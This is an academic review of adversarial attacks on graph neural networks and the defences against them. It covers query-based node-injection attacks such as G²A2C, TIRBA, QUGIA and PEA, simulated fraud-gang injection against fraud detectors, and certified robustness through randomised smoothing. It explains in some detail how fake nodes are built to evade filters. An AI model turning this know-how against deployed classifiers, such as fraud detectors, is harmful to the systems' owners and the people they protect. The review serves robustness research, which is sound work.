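Adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy under attack by 14 to 26 points and lowered its accuracy on clean graphs by at most two points. A GCN gained much less, about six points on Citeseer. Under the same attack on Citeseer, the adversarially trained GPRGNN clearly outperformed Soft-Median-GDC, which reached 52.6%.

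The owner also has to decide which attacks to train against. If an attack can replace all of a paper's links, the safest response is to ignore links. On a small social network, GPRGNN learned to ignore them almost entirely. Gosch and colleagues therefore developed LR-BCD, a version of the attack that limits the changes at each node to half the number of its links. After training against LR-BCD, the network still used the links. On Citeseer, it classified 73.7% of papers correctly without an attack and 70.1% under LR-BCD.

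These experiments tested only changes to links. FLAG, a method from 2020, applies adversarial training to node features. At each training step, it shifts these features slightly in a direction that raises the loss and trains the model on the result. This exposes the model to small changes in genuine papers, but an injected fake paper can have any permitted feature values, so FLAG needs a separate test against injection.

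Foth and colleagues tested adversarial training against injected nodes. It barely helped a GCN, but it made Graphormer, otherwise one of their least robust transformers, far more robust than the adversarially trained GCN. This fits the results for GPRGNN, because Graphormer can also learn how much weight to give other nodes.

### Defences and benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Recent work covers more kinds of attack, but adaptive tests are still uncommon. Ngo and colleagues ran more than 453,000 experiments but excluded attacks designed to get around a particular defence. They did run PR-BCD both on a surrogate and directly on the defended models, and the results differed only marginally. However, applying a standard gradient attack to a defended model is only the third step of the recipe for adaptive attacks, and the attack may still fail because of bad gradients.

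In *ZeroGAR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that classify nodes in a new graph without any training on it. The attacks included injected nodes and were all generated using a GCN surrogate. Existing defences did not help consistently. Changing links lowered the accuracy of models based on graph neural networks by an average of 18% of its original value, compared with 2% to 3% for models based on large language models. Language models may depend less on links, but they also differ more from the GCN for which the attacker optimised the changes, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

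*RGDM* (2026) describes a defence that adds computer-generated graph structures to the training data, and tests it against an attacker who knows about it. The attacker runs Meta-attack on the extended graph, and RGDM still improves the robustness of a model trained on that graph. This is a more demanding test than reusing an attack made against a GCN. However, the attacker acts only after the generator has finished, so the test doesn't show whether changes to the original graph could mislead the generator.

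*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) covers injected nodes, but its defence is provable, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the tested attack is designed.

*GPROMPTSHIELD* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for models that the owner trains once and then adapts to new graphs. To adapt the model, the owner keeps the network's weights fixed and learns a "prompt", a list of numbers to add to the nodes' features. An attacker who changes the new graph's links can make the owner learn a harmful prompt.

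Song and colleagues propose two defences. The first, MD-PT, learns separate prompts for nodes with few links, nodes that differ from their neighbours, and nodes with links that a detector flags as suspicious. The second, IA-PT, trains an MLP on the few known labels and uses the MLP's most confident predictions as extra labels for learning the prompt.

Their paper reports results under "adaptive attacks", but these come from the altered graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues had published, designed against SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and GCN-Jaccard. No attack was designed against GPromptShield. With ten labelled papers per class and one of the two pre-trained networks, the accuracies on Cora-ML in per cent were:

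| Graph designed against | SVD-GCN | GRAND | GNNGuard | GCN-Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPF, an earlier prompt method | 53.6 | 37.0 | 54.8 | 44.3 |
| MD-PT | 44.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| IA-PT | 68.1 | 65.9 | 67.1 | 68.0 |

IA-PT did much better than the earlier method on all four graphs, while MD-PT did worse than the earlier method on two of them. IA-PT's extra labels come from an MLP that doesn't use the graph's links, so changing links can't affect them. An attacker who alters words could corrupt those labels, but none of the tests included such an attack.

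An attacker who knows about MD-PT could try to keep altered nodes above its degree and similarity thresholds. Song and colleagues themselves explain in an appendix that attackers can defeat a defence based on a fixed property by preserving that property.

The MD-PT paper also offers a proof that a suitable prompt can exactly restore the model's output on the clean graph. The proof assumes a linear model and inverts a matrix with one row per node and one column per prompt. The matrix can be inverted only if there are as many prompts as nodes. MD-PT uses only a handful of prompts, so the proof doesn't cover the method as tested.

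### Checking a claim of robustness

The failures described above suggest several things to check when a paper presents a defence as robust:

- **The model under attack.** The attacker should work on the complete defended model, and the paper should explain how the attack deals with filters and other steps that block gradients. Graphs designed against other defences are a useful first test but not a substitute.
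- **Weaker attacks.** If a copied or random attack does more damage than the adaptive one, the adaptive attack isn't working properly. This happened to Foth and colleagues with SAN on a set of online discussions, where an attack copied from a GCN did more damage. They suggest that their smooth version of the model may have made the gradients noisy. The result that counts is the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks.
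- **The undefended model.** It needs the same care as the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues made their GCN substantially more robust just by tuning its settings, without lowering its accuracy on clean graphs. A defence can look good simply because the researchers compared it with a badly tuned GCN.
- **A model that the attack can't affect.** For changed links and fake nodes, this is an MLP. For altered features, Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest label propagation, which uses only links and known labels. If the defended model does worse than this baseline under attack, the defence isn't worth using at that budget.
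- **The learning setting.** The test should be inductive, so that the model can't have memorised the clean test nodes.
- **The kind and size of change.** Robustness to changed links says little about fake nodes or altered words. The budget should also limit the changes around each node, because a small percentage of all links can be enough to replace every link of many papers.

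## Injection attacks without a view of the model, since 2022

TDGIA, G-NIA and most other injection attacks compute their fake nodes using gradients from the victim model or a surrogate. An outsider can't compute gradients through a model that runs on someone else's server, and a surrogate helps only as far as it resembles that model. Since 2022, researchers have developed attacks that need neither the victim model's gradients nor a surrogate. Most of them learn from the victim model's outputs for the attacker's queries.

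### What the attacker gets back

Papers use "black-box" for four different situations. The attacker may see the model's score for every class, only the winning label, or the node embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that a network computes for each node on the way to a prediction. In the fourth situation, the attacker gets no output from the model and has to rely on a surrogate model or on the structure of the graph.

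Suppose a fake node lowers the probability of the target's true class from 0.9 to 0.6. An attacker who sees these probabilities knows that the node helped and can build on it, but one who sees only labels cannot tell, because the predicted label stays the same. *PEANUT* mentions a 2023 attack that injects nodes using labels alone, but that attack targets models that classify whole graphs instead of single nodes.

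The attackers described below all know the graph and its features. Only the model is hidden from them.

Queries are also riskier here than with images. To learn how the model reacts to a fake paper, the attacker normally has to add it to the graph, where the owner might notice it. The attacker can test fake nodes privately only if the service accepts a whole graph as input.

### Reinforcement learning on the victim's scores

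Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks*, used reinforcement learning, as NIPA had, but took the rewards from the victim model instead of a surrogate model. Their attack, GA2C, produces only binary features. *Let Graph be the Go Board* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) introduced its successor, G²A2C, which also handles continuous features. Both are evasion attacks on one target at a time.

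An attack by G²A2C goes through these steps:

1. The state is the current graph, including any fake nodes. The attacker's networks read the part within two steps of the target.
2. The first action creates a fake node. For 0/1 features, a network scores every word, adds random noise and rounds each result to 0 or 1. For continuous features, it draws the values from a normal distribution with a learned mean and spread.
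3. The second action links the fake node to an existing one. Another network scores the possible partners, and the attack draws one at random, favouring high scores. The target's neighbours get a bonus that multiplies their odds by about 2.7, because a fake node too far from the target has no effect. GA2C considered partners in the whole graph, while G²A2C looks only within two steps.
4. The attacker queries the model and computes the reward for the new link.

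The attack repeats the third and fourth steps for each further link, and starts again with another fake node if the budget allows. It stops when the prediction changes. The reward is

```
reward = loss after the link − loss before the link

where loss = −ln( probability of the class the model first predicted )
```

Creating a node gives no reward, since an isolated node can't affect the target. Flipping the prediction adds a bonus. If a link lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.69 and the reward is 0.59. This calculation needs scores, so neither version works if the model returns only labels.

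A third network, the critic, predicts the total reward still to come. In this method, called advantage actor-critic, training makes an action more likely if the reward is higher than the critic predicted, and less likely if it is lower. For example, if the reward is 0.59, the link becomes more likely if the critic predicted 0.4 and less likely if it predicted 0.8. Ju and colleagues preferred this method to Q-learning, which estimates a value for every possible action, because there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 words from 1,000. Actor-critic needs only one probability per word.

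They call G²A2C "gradient-free", but this refers only to the victim. The attacker's own three networks learn by gradient descent in the usual way.

Ju and colleagues tested G²A2C on eight graphs, with one fake node and one link per target. The table gives the percentage of nodes that a GCN misclassified on five of them:

| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Reddit | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
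| No attack | 18.4 | 21.1 | 21.9 | 8.5 | 24.3 |
| Random features, link chosen by Nettack | 24.3 | 32.1 | 46.7 | 31.2 | 63.3 |
| G²A2C's features, link chosen by Nettack | 27.4 | 37.2 | 53.6 | 63.2 | 78.6 |
| TDGIA | 29.5 | 44.2 | 67.2 | 91.8 | 93.3 |
| G-NIA | 24.3 | 36.5 | 68.3 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| G²A2C | 36.3 | 49.4 | 74.1 | 98.7 | 97.4 |

G²A2C came first on all eight graphs, one to seven points ahead of the strongest rival. It also stayed ahead of TDGIA and G-NIA on the three citation graphs when the victim was a GAT, APPNP or a GCN without the ReLU. However, the rivals worked from a GCN surrogate, while G²A2C could query the victim. Unsurprisingly, the result shows that querying the victim helps an attack more than using a surrogate does. Ju and colleagues don't report the number of queries, but every link that the attack tries during training requires one.

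For Citeseer, Reddit and the product graph, Ju and colleagues list error rates for a GCN that are identical to those the 2021 paper on single-node injection reported for a GAT. The identical figures are those without an attack, under AFGSM and under G-NIA. If they copied these figures, G²A2C attacked a different model from the attacks it was compared with on those three graphs, so the results on Cora and Pubmed are better evidence.

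Using three fake nodes per target instead of one reduced the GCN's accuracy to around 10% on every graph tested. Adding more links to the same fake node helped the attack least.

*Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) also trains an agent on query results alone. The agent selects the fake node's features within a fixed budget to control how conspicuous the node is.

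### TIRBA: features and links together

G²A2C's feature network generates the fake node's features, and its link network then uses them to choose a link, so the choice of link cannot influence the features. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* presents TIRBA, which keeps the actor-critic method and the reward but lets the two networks exchange information. Each network is a small GAT that receives the other's intermediate results and a description of the target halfway through its computation.

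TIRBA also steers its search toward the target's second most probable class. It averages the features of known nodes in that class and adds α times this average to the word scores. With α = 5, a word that appears in 40% of the class's papers gains 2 points, while a word that appears in 1% gains only 0.05. G²A2C has to find such words by trial and error. In tests that removed one part of TIRBA at a time, the attack weakened most without this guidance.

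The critic also changed and now receives the difference between the target's internal representation and the average of its original neighbours, which shows more clearly how far the fake node has pulled the target away from them.

The tests allowed one fake node and one link per target, and again the paper gives no query count. The percentages of nodes that a GCN misclassified were:

| | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
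|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19.8 | 31.6 | 21.5 | 23.7 |
| Random fake node | 23.7 | 37.0 | 22.8 | 62.8 |
| PGD | 48.0 | 58.6 | 52.4 | 69.2 |
| G²A2C | 33.1 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| TIRBA | 63.8 | 74.0 | 58.9 | 88.8 |

TIRBA was the strongest attack in all 16 combinations of four models and four graphs, leading the next best by about 4 to 26 points. The largest lead was against APPNP on Cora, where the model misclassified 31.4% of nodes even without an attack, compared with 19.8% for the GCN. Poor training of APPNP may have inflated that lead.

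These figures provide little evidence about the joint choice of features and links, because TIRBA always attaches its first link to the target and so has no link to choose when the budget is one. G²A2C has to learn where to put its only link, and if it picks a neighbour of the target, the fake node's words have less effect on the target. Part of TIRBA's advantage over G²A2C may therefore come from the fixed link. A version of G²A2C with the same rule would have been a useful control.

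The features may also differ in kind. G²A2C rounds them to 0 or 1, whereas TIRBA's formula leaves them unrounded, between 0 and 1. TIRBA limits the sum of these values, so a fake paper could contain small fractions of many words. On graphs with 0/1 features, this would give it an advantage that no real paper could have. NIPA's results depended on similar fractional entries.

On Pubmed, a random fake node raised the error rate from 23.7% to 62.8%, so well over half of TIRBA's effect there required no optimisation. TIRBA's 88.8% error rate is close to the 90% that Finkelshtein and colleagues reached on the same graph in 2020, using one fake neighbour and gradients. An attacker who can query the model for scores may therefore do almost as well as one with access to its internals, at least on this graph.

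### Starting from a copy of the target

Liu, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, aimed to lower accuracy on the whole test set while getting past homophily defenders. HAO gets past these defenders but weakens attacks on undefended models. Their attack, QUGIA, starts with a fake node that exactly copies a target node and changes only a limited number of its features, rather than using a reward for similarity.

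QUGIA adds one fake node at a time:

1. Pick the target that has the most neighbours in the test set. Link the fake node to it and to a few of those neighbours, chosen at random.
2. Copy the target's features, then change K of them. Each changed feature moves to whichever end of the permitted range is further away, so a 0/1 entry simply flips.
3. Query the model. The loss adds up, over the linked nodes, the lead of the true class over its strongest rival. Like TDGIA's loss, it levels off for nodes that are already wrong, in this case once the rival is 0.05 ahead.
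4. Propose a different set of K features, keep it if the loss falls, and repeat until all the linked nodes are wrong or the attempts run out.

QUGIA records how the loss responded when it tried each feature, and uses this to set the probability of proposing that feature again. It also replaces fewer features as the search goes on. If K is 20, an early proposal might replace ten of the current choices and a late one only two. At the end, QUGIA assigns any leftover links to the nodes closest to being misclassified.

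A small K keeps the fake node similar to its target. If the target has 20 words and the fake node has those plus ten others, their cosine similarity is 20/√(20·30) = 0.82, far above what a filter would normally remove. The target's neighbours tend to resemble it, so they tend to resemble the fake node too.

TDGIA targets nodes with few links because their predicted labels are the easiest to change. QUGIA favors a group of linked targets, since one fake node can then influence several at once and its features also reach each target through the others. Choosing targets this way makes sense when the attacker wants each fake node to cause as many errors as possible.

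Liu and colleagues tested QUGIA on six graphs in the inductive setting. The fake nodes made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the graph, and none could have more links than the average node. For competing attacks that needed gradients, they provided a surrogate with the victim's architecture, which an outsider would not normally know. The table shows the results with 5% fake nodes, averaged separately over three undefended models (GCN, GAT and APPNP) and three homophily defenders, including GNNGuard. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

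| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, strongest rival | 0.898 | 0.919 | 0.924 | 0.881 |
| Undefended, QUGIA | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.820 | 0.778 |
| Defended, strongest rival | 0.908 | 0.942 | 0.925 | 0.856 |
| Defended, QUGIA | 0.818 | 0.839 | 0.833 | 0.765 |

The paper calls these figures accuracies, but they are probably fractions of the accuracy without an attack, since some values for Citeseer reach 1.000 and no model classifies Citeseer perfectly. If so, QUGIA cut the undefended models' correct predictions on Cora by about 18%, and the strongest rival cut them by about 10%.

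The homophily defenders did hardly better than the undefended models against QUGIA. Besides the similarity of the fake nodes, the attack's search method probably explains this. QUGIA queries the defended model itself, so it drops any change that the filter cancels out. It uses no gradients, so a defence that blocks or distorts them doesn't hinder it. Query attacks of this kind are therefore an easy way to run the adaptive tests that Mujkanovic and colleagues called for.

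Liu and colleagues limited G²A2C to the same number of queries per fake node as QUGIA, which makes this the fairest comparison of query use so far, but they don't give the limit in the main paper. QUGIA also takes the nodes' labels as an input. An attacker who didn't know the labels could use the model's predictions on the clean graph instead, but would waste some effort on nodes the model already misclassified.

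### PEANUT: a single query

The attack in *PEANUT*, called PEA in the paper's latest version, queries the model once, on the clean graph, and then computes all the fake links directly. It needs no training and never tests a fake node. For node classification, it uses the scores of all nodes. To attack models that make one prediction for a whole graph, it needs the node embeddings, which a service is less likely to reveal than scores.

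PEA's fake nodes have no features at all by default. They do damage as relays, since in a two-layer network a fake node collects signals from the nodes it is linked to and passes the mixture back to them. For a GCN without the ReLU, and with the weights of existing links held fixed, the change in the genuine nodes' scores is

```
change = B · Bᵀ · H

where B = the weights of the links between genuine nodes and fake ones
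      H = the scores that the nodes' own features would give, before any mixing
```

The attacker wants the largest total change for a limited sum of squared link weights, and gets it by making every column of B a multiple of the dominant eigenvector of HHᵀ. This eigenvector is the pattern across nodes that accounts for most of the variation in H. The attacker can't see H, so PEA uses the model's output Z instead. It also sets negative link weights to zero.

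Suppose three nodes have no links to each other and scores of 3, 4 and 0, where a positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The dominant eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A fake node linked with these weights receives 0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · 4 = 5 and sends back 3, 4 and 0. The first two scores double. This is the largest change this budget allows, but it doesn't change any labels.

PEA maximises the size of the change without regard to its direction, a weakness the paper acknowledges. It does flip labels in practice, but only with enough fake nodes. The table shows by how many percentage points each attack lowered the accuracy of a GCN without the ReLU. ATDGIA is Chen and colleagues' improved version of TDGIA.

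| | Cora, 1% fakes | Cora, 5% | Citeseer, 1% | Citeseer, 5% | Pubmed, 1% | Pubmed, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATDGIA | 2.2 | 28.3 | 0.8 | 10.3 | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| G²A2C | 2.2 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 13.3 | 20.1 |
| Random link weights | 0.9 | 33.3 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 29.4 |
| PEA | 0.7 | 41.6 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 6.3 | 35.5 |

With 1% fake nodes, PEA was weaker than G²A2C on all three graphs, though G²A2C's result on Pubmed varied greatly between runs. With 5%, PEA was the strongest attack on Cora and Pubmed. With 10%, it lowered accuracy on Cora by 59 points and did more damage than the other attacks in the table on all three graphs, though a simple rule that weights the fake links by degree did slightly better than PEA on Pubmed.

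Random weights came within about eight points of PEA throughout, so most of the damage comes from the test allowing links of any weight. On Cora, 27 fake nodes have a budget equivalent to about 130 ordinary links. But the budget limits the sum of the squared weights, so small weights use very little of it. If PEA spread this budget evenly over all 73,116 possible links, each would have a weight of about 0.04 and their total weight would be about 3,000, compared with 130 for the rivals' ordinary links.

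The attack uses fractional link strengths such as 0.04, which are impossible in a citation network because a paper either cites another or doesn't. It works because common software for graph neural networks accepts any numbers in the adjacency matrix. Checking that every entry is 0 or 1 would stop this version. Another version uses ordinary links, but the paper tests it mainly on molecules and says its performance could be improved.

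Two other results suggest simple protections. GraphSAGE, which averages over neighbours instead of summing, lost only three points of accuracy on Cora with 5% fake nodes that had no features, but 55 when the fake nodes had random features. When the fake nodes had the features of randomly chosen genuine papers, GCN-Jaccard's filter, set to remove links with similarity below 0.05, cut the loss from 46 points to less than one. This stricter filter also removed genuine links and lowered accuracy on the clean graph by about three points.

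For Cora, one query returns seven scores for each of 2,708 papers, or 18,956 numbers. If a service answered questions about only one paper at a time, the attacker would need 2,708 requests to get the same scores, but none of them would involve a fake node, so the owner would see nothing unusual in the graph until the attack itself.

### G²A2C as a common yardstick

The attacks differ too much in their rules for a direct ranking:

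| | What the attacker sees | Queries | Fake nodes and links | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G²A2C | Scores | Many, number not given | 1 node and 1 link per target | One target |
| TIRBA | Scores | Many, number not given | 1 node and 1 link per target | One target |
| QUGIA | Scores | Many, capped | 1% to 5% of the graph, average number of links | Whole test set |
| PEA | Scores of all nodes | 1 | 0.1% to 10% of the graph, weighted links | Whole test set |

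G²A2C appears in all the comparisons, and its results depend heavily on the budget. With a fake node for every target, it raised the GCN's error rate on Cora by 13 to 18 points. When all targets had to share a limited number of fake nodes, it did much worse. In the QUGIA tests with 5% fake nodes, it was the weakest attack on undefended models for Cora and Pubmed.

This is no surprise, since G²A2C cannot choose which targets should get a fake node. For the PEA comparison, the researchers stopped G²A2C once it had used up the shared budget. The large leads of QUGIA and PEA over G²A2C show that attacking one target at a time is a poor way to damage a whole graph, but not that either method would beat G²A2C, let alone TIRBA, against a single target.

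Attacks that use a surrogate model also remain competitive. In the TIRBA tests, PGD, which follows gradients, did better than G²A2C against the GCN on three of the four graphs. In the QUGIA tests, the strongest rival on every graph in the table used a surrogate.

### Fraud, traffic and other graphs

As with G-NIA, a single fake node injected by G²A2C did far more damage on Reddit and the product graph than on citation graphs with 0/1 features. A system with continuous features could therefore be more vulnerable than one would expect from the Cora results.

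The ranking of the attacks may not carry over either. PEA's weighted links are unrealistic for citations but normal in traffic forecasting, where a link's weight reflects the distance between two sensors. *PEANUT* tested PEA on three traffic datasets with forecasts one hour ahead. On the first, PEA raised the average error from 1.79 to 2.62 at the largest budget, but weighting the fake links by each sensor's number of neighbours raised it to 2.91. This simpler rule also raised the error most on the largest of the three networks.

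Papers on injection attacks most often justify their work with the example of fraud detection. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2025) tested injection attacks in this setting on three kinds of data: news stories and the users who shared them, online reviews, and medical insurance claims from a real insurer. In each case, they simulated a group of fraudsters who add new nodes so that a detector classifies their existing fraud nodes as benign.

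Unlike citation graphs, fraud-detection graphs have only two classes, and fraud is rare. Homophily is weak around fraud nodes because they often connect to benign nodes or imitate them. Researchers have built special detectors to cope with this, and these detectors are harder to attack than an ordinary GCN. Earlier multi-target attacks chose their targets at random, while Choi and colleagues targeted groups of fraud nodes related by shared metadata or by relations in the data.

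The MonTi attack generates the features and links of all its fake nodes at once, so it can vary the number of links per fake node and account for how the fake nodes and targets affect each other. The attacker knows the graph and some of the labels but never queries the detector. MonTi relies on a surrogate model, so it belongs to the fourth kind of black box.

Choi and colleagues report that MonTi substantially outperformed earlier injection attacks on five graphs. Injection can evidently work on data quite unlike Cora. Because MonTi was designed for this scenario and the earlier attacks for others, the result also suggests that success on citation graphs is a poor guide to which attack is most dangerous on other kinds of graph.

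The simulation may still make the attack look easier than it would be in practice. In this data, two news stories are linked if several users shared both, and insurance claims are linked by rules that experts defined. A fraudster can't add such a link directly. They would have to behave in a way that leads the system to create it, which might also create links they don't want.

The insurance data came from a real company, but the attacks on it were simulated, as in all the experiments above. Although Choi and colleagues cite evidence that fraudsters increasingly work in groups, none of these studies documents a case of anyone using injected nodes to deceive a deployed graph neural network.

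## Proved guarantees against injected nodes, since 2023

A defence that has withstood every attack so far may still fail against the next one, as the adaptive tests of 2022 showed. A certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same under any attack within a stated budget, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

Attacks give a lower bound on the share of a model's predictions that are vulnerable, and certificates give an upper bound. For example, if an attack flips 30% of the predictions and certificates cover 60%, then between 30% and 40% are vulnerable. The other 10% are undecided, because the lack of a proof doesn't mean that an attack exists. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof holds.

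### Voting over thinned copies

Many certificates for injected nodes use randomised smoothing. The model's owner makes many copies of the graph, deletes nodes and links at random in each copy, runs the model on all of them and takes the majority vote. Deleting a node here means removing all its links.

Suppose a one-layer network classifies a target node. In each random copy of the graph, each node except the target is deleted with probability 0.9, and each link with probability 0.8. An injected neighbour can affect the prediction on a copy only if both the neighbour and its link to the target survive, which has a probability of 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.02. If the attacker adds 20 such neighbours, none of them can affect the prediction in 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of copies.

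In those copies, the votes split just as they do on the clean graph. A class with a share s of the clean vote therefore keeps at least 0.67 · s after the attack, even if every other copy votes against it. Whatever words the fake papers contain, the prediction is safe if 0.67 · s is above one half, which means a clean share of more than about 75%.

However, the thinning removes genuine neighbours as often as fake ones. A paper with four genuine neighbours has none left in 92% of copies, so most votes depend only on the paper's own words.

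### More layers, more routes

In a two-layer network, an injected node can also reach the target through another node. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, bounded the chance that anything gets through by counting routes. With the probabilities from the example, a direct link survives in 2% of copies and a two-step route in at most 0.02², or 0.04%. If the attacker has 20 direct links and 100 two-step routes, the chance that at least one survives is no more than

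1 − 0.98²⁰ · 0.9996¹⁰⁰ = 0.36,

compared with 0.33 for the direct links alone.

A two-step route through a genuine neighbour exists only in copies that keep that neighbour's link, so the unaffected copies are not a representative sample of the clean ones. Lai and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which every affected copy switches from the leading class to its rival. The lead must then exceed twice the probability that a copy is affected, or 0.72 here. With two classes, the leading class needs more than 86% of the clean votes.

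### Node-aware bi-smoothing

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, published the first certificate against injected nodes for node classification in general. It deletes each node, including the target, with probability pₙ and each link with probability pₑ. The attacker may inject up to ρ nodes with any features and up to τ links each. The proof avoids counting routes by requiring every injected link in the whole graph to disappear, so it works for any number of layers:

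```
s  = p_e + p_n − p_e·p_n
p̃  = ( p_n + (1 − p_n)·s^τ )^ρ

the prediction is certified if   p̃ · ( p_A − p_B + 1 ) > 1

where s   = the chance that an injected link disappears because the copy
            deletes the link or the node at its other end
      p̃   = the chance that all injected links disappear
      p_A = the leading class's share of the clean vote
      p_B = the runner-up's share
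```

With two classes, the condition becomes p̃ · p_A > ½, the same rule as in the one-layer example. If p̃ is one half or less, the method can't certify any prediction, however one-sided the vote is. The owner estimates the shares from 100,000 copies and allows for sampling error, so the guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

Lai and colleagues compared this scheme with an older one that deletes only links. With at most five links per injected node and no retraining, the best accuracies in per cent were:

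| | Clean | Certified, 3 injected nodes | Certified, 10 injected nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, deleting links only | 80.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Cora-ML, deleting nodes and links | 73.5 | 73.0 | 72.9 |
| Citeseer, deleting links only | 70.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Citeseer, deleting nodes and links | 67.4 | 66.6 | 66.6 |

Deleting only links fails because three injected nodes have 15 links, and all 15 must be deleted. Even if each link is deleted with probability pₑ = 0.9, this happens in only 21% of copies. Deleting an injected node, by contrast, removes all its links at once.

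### Why the certified accuracy hardly falls

The figures of 73.5% and 72.9% are close because the smoothed model hardly uses links. If pₙ is above one half, most copies delete the target itself, which leaves it without neighbours. A GCN then classifies the target from its own words alone, so it predicts the same class in all of these copies, and that class always wins the vote. The main evasion results use values of pₙ above 0.7.

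At test time, the smoothed model therefore gives the answer the GCN would give if the target had no links. Like an MLP, it is safe from any number of nodes injected after training, and showing this requires no proof about random copies.

Lai and colleagues recognise that an MLP is immune to injected nodes, and they report only settings where their model has higher clean accuracy than an MLP. When pₙ is above one half, the links can't decide the vote, so any accuracy advantage over an MLP must come from training, when the network still sees some links.

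### The limit on links per fake node

The certificate depends heavily on τ. With pₙ = 0.9 and pₑ = 0.8, p̃ stays above one half for at most this many injected nodes:

| Links per injected node | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most injected nodes | 346 | 71 | 20 | 7 | 6 |

Chen and colleagues allowed 60 fake papers with 20 links each when they tested HAO on Cora, and the KDD Cup allowed 500 with 100 each. Both budgets far exceed the corresponding limits in the table. Lai and colleagues justify small values of τ by noting that many attacks limit fake nodes to the average number of links to avoid detection. An owner could also enforce a limit on links, but genuine new papers often cite dozens of others.

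### Certificates against poisoning

In a poisoning attack, the model's weights can change too. Lai and colleagues treat training and prediction as one calculation, so the owner has to train a new model on every copy. They used 1,000 copies for poisoning and 100,000 for evasion.

There are two versions. The first, node-aware-include, leaves nodes without links out of training but still lets the model vote on them. Its condition is the same as for evasion. The second, node-aware-exclude, doesn't count a copy's vote if the target has no links in that copy, so the links really do matter. It needs an extra assumption, that the attacker adds no more links to a node than it already has. The condition becomes

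```
p̃ · ( p_A − p_B·(1 − r')/(1 − r) + 1 − r' )  >  1 − r'

where r  = p_n + (1 − p_n)·s^d      the chance that a target with d links
                                    has none left in a copy
      r' = p_n + (1 − p_n)·s^(2d)   the same after the attacker doubles
                                    the number of links
```

The shares p_A and p_B still refer to all copies, including those that don't vote. The accuracies in per cent on Cora-ML, with up to five links per injected node, were:

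| | Clean | Certified, 3 nodes | Certified, 5 nodes | Certified, 10 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging, which trains on random subsets of nodes | 74.4 | 35.4 | 16.3 | 0 |
| Node-aware-include | 77.0 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 35.1 |
| Node-aware-exclude | 81.9 | 66.6 | 58.7 | 55.4 |

The node-aware-exclude results look best, but they need checking. For pₑ = 0.1 and pₙ = 0.9, the paper lists 42.9% of Cora-ML papers as certified against 20 injected nodes. But p̃ is only 0.46 at these settings, and the printed condition can't hold for any vote unless p̃ exceeds one half. The calculation behind the figures may therefore differ from the printed condition.

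A model can resist an actual attack without having a proved guarantee. With gentler thinning (pₑ = 0.1, pₙ = 0.7), node-aware-include's accuracy on Cora-ML fell only from 81.4% to 80.8% when the attacker used HAO to inject 50 nodes, while an ordinary GCN's fell from 81.6% to 76.4%. But with the same thinning, node-aware-include certified no predictions, even against ten injected nodes.

### One set of fake nodes against many targets

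Certifying each target separately overestimates the attacker, because it assumes they can build a different graph for every target. The targets actually share one graph, and a link that the attacker uses on one target has little effect on a distant one. The collective certificate of 2024 uses this to bound how many predictions can change at once.

Suppose an attacker has 100 fake nodes with six links each, and the smoothing uses pₑ = 0.8 and pₙ = 0.9. There are 100 targets, each with a lead of 0.9. By the rule for the worst case, a target loses its certificate once something gets through with a probability of 0.45, which takes 30 direct links. The attacker can afford this for any single target, so none is certain to be safe on its own. But 600 links are enough for only 20 targets, so about 80 predictions must stay the same. (Two-step routes lower this number slightly.)

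For a two-layer network, the full problem is:

```
maximise   the number of targets marked as lost

subject to
  a1·n1(v) + a2·n2(v) ≥ −ln( 1 − lead(v)/2 )   for every lost target v
  each injected node has at most τ links

where q     = (1 − p_e)·(1 − p_n)
      a1    = −ln( 1 − q )
      a2    = −ln( 1 − q² )
      n1(v) = the number of direct links from injected nodes to v
      n2(v) = the number of two-step routes from injected nodes to v
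```

Every target that the optimal solution does not mark as lost is safe. The problem is NP-hard, partly because links are either present or absent. It is also quadratic. A two-step route through a second injected node requires two injected links, so n₂ contains products of unknowns.

Lai and colleagues relax the problem of finding the maximum number of lost targets into a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. They let links and lost targets take fractional values and replace each product with a new variable subject to linear constraints. The relaxation cannot lower this maximum, so the certificate stays valid but may cover fewer nodes.

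A standard relaxation needs a new variable for each combination of a target and a pair of injected nodes. A second version first sums each injected node's links to other injected nodes, so it needs only one new variable for each combination of a target and an injected node. With 140 injected nodes and 100 targets, this reduces the number of new variables from about two million to 14,000.

The tests used 100 correctly classified targets at a time. The percentages with a certificate were:

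| Injected nodes | 20 | 50 | 100 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, one by one | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cora-ML, standard relaxation | 92.0 | 76.8 | 45.2 | 17.8 |
| Cora-ML, second relaxation | 92.6 | 83.6 | 68.6 | 56.4 |
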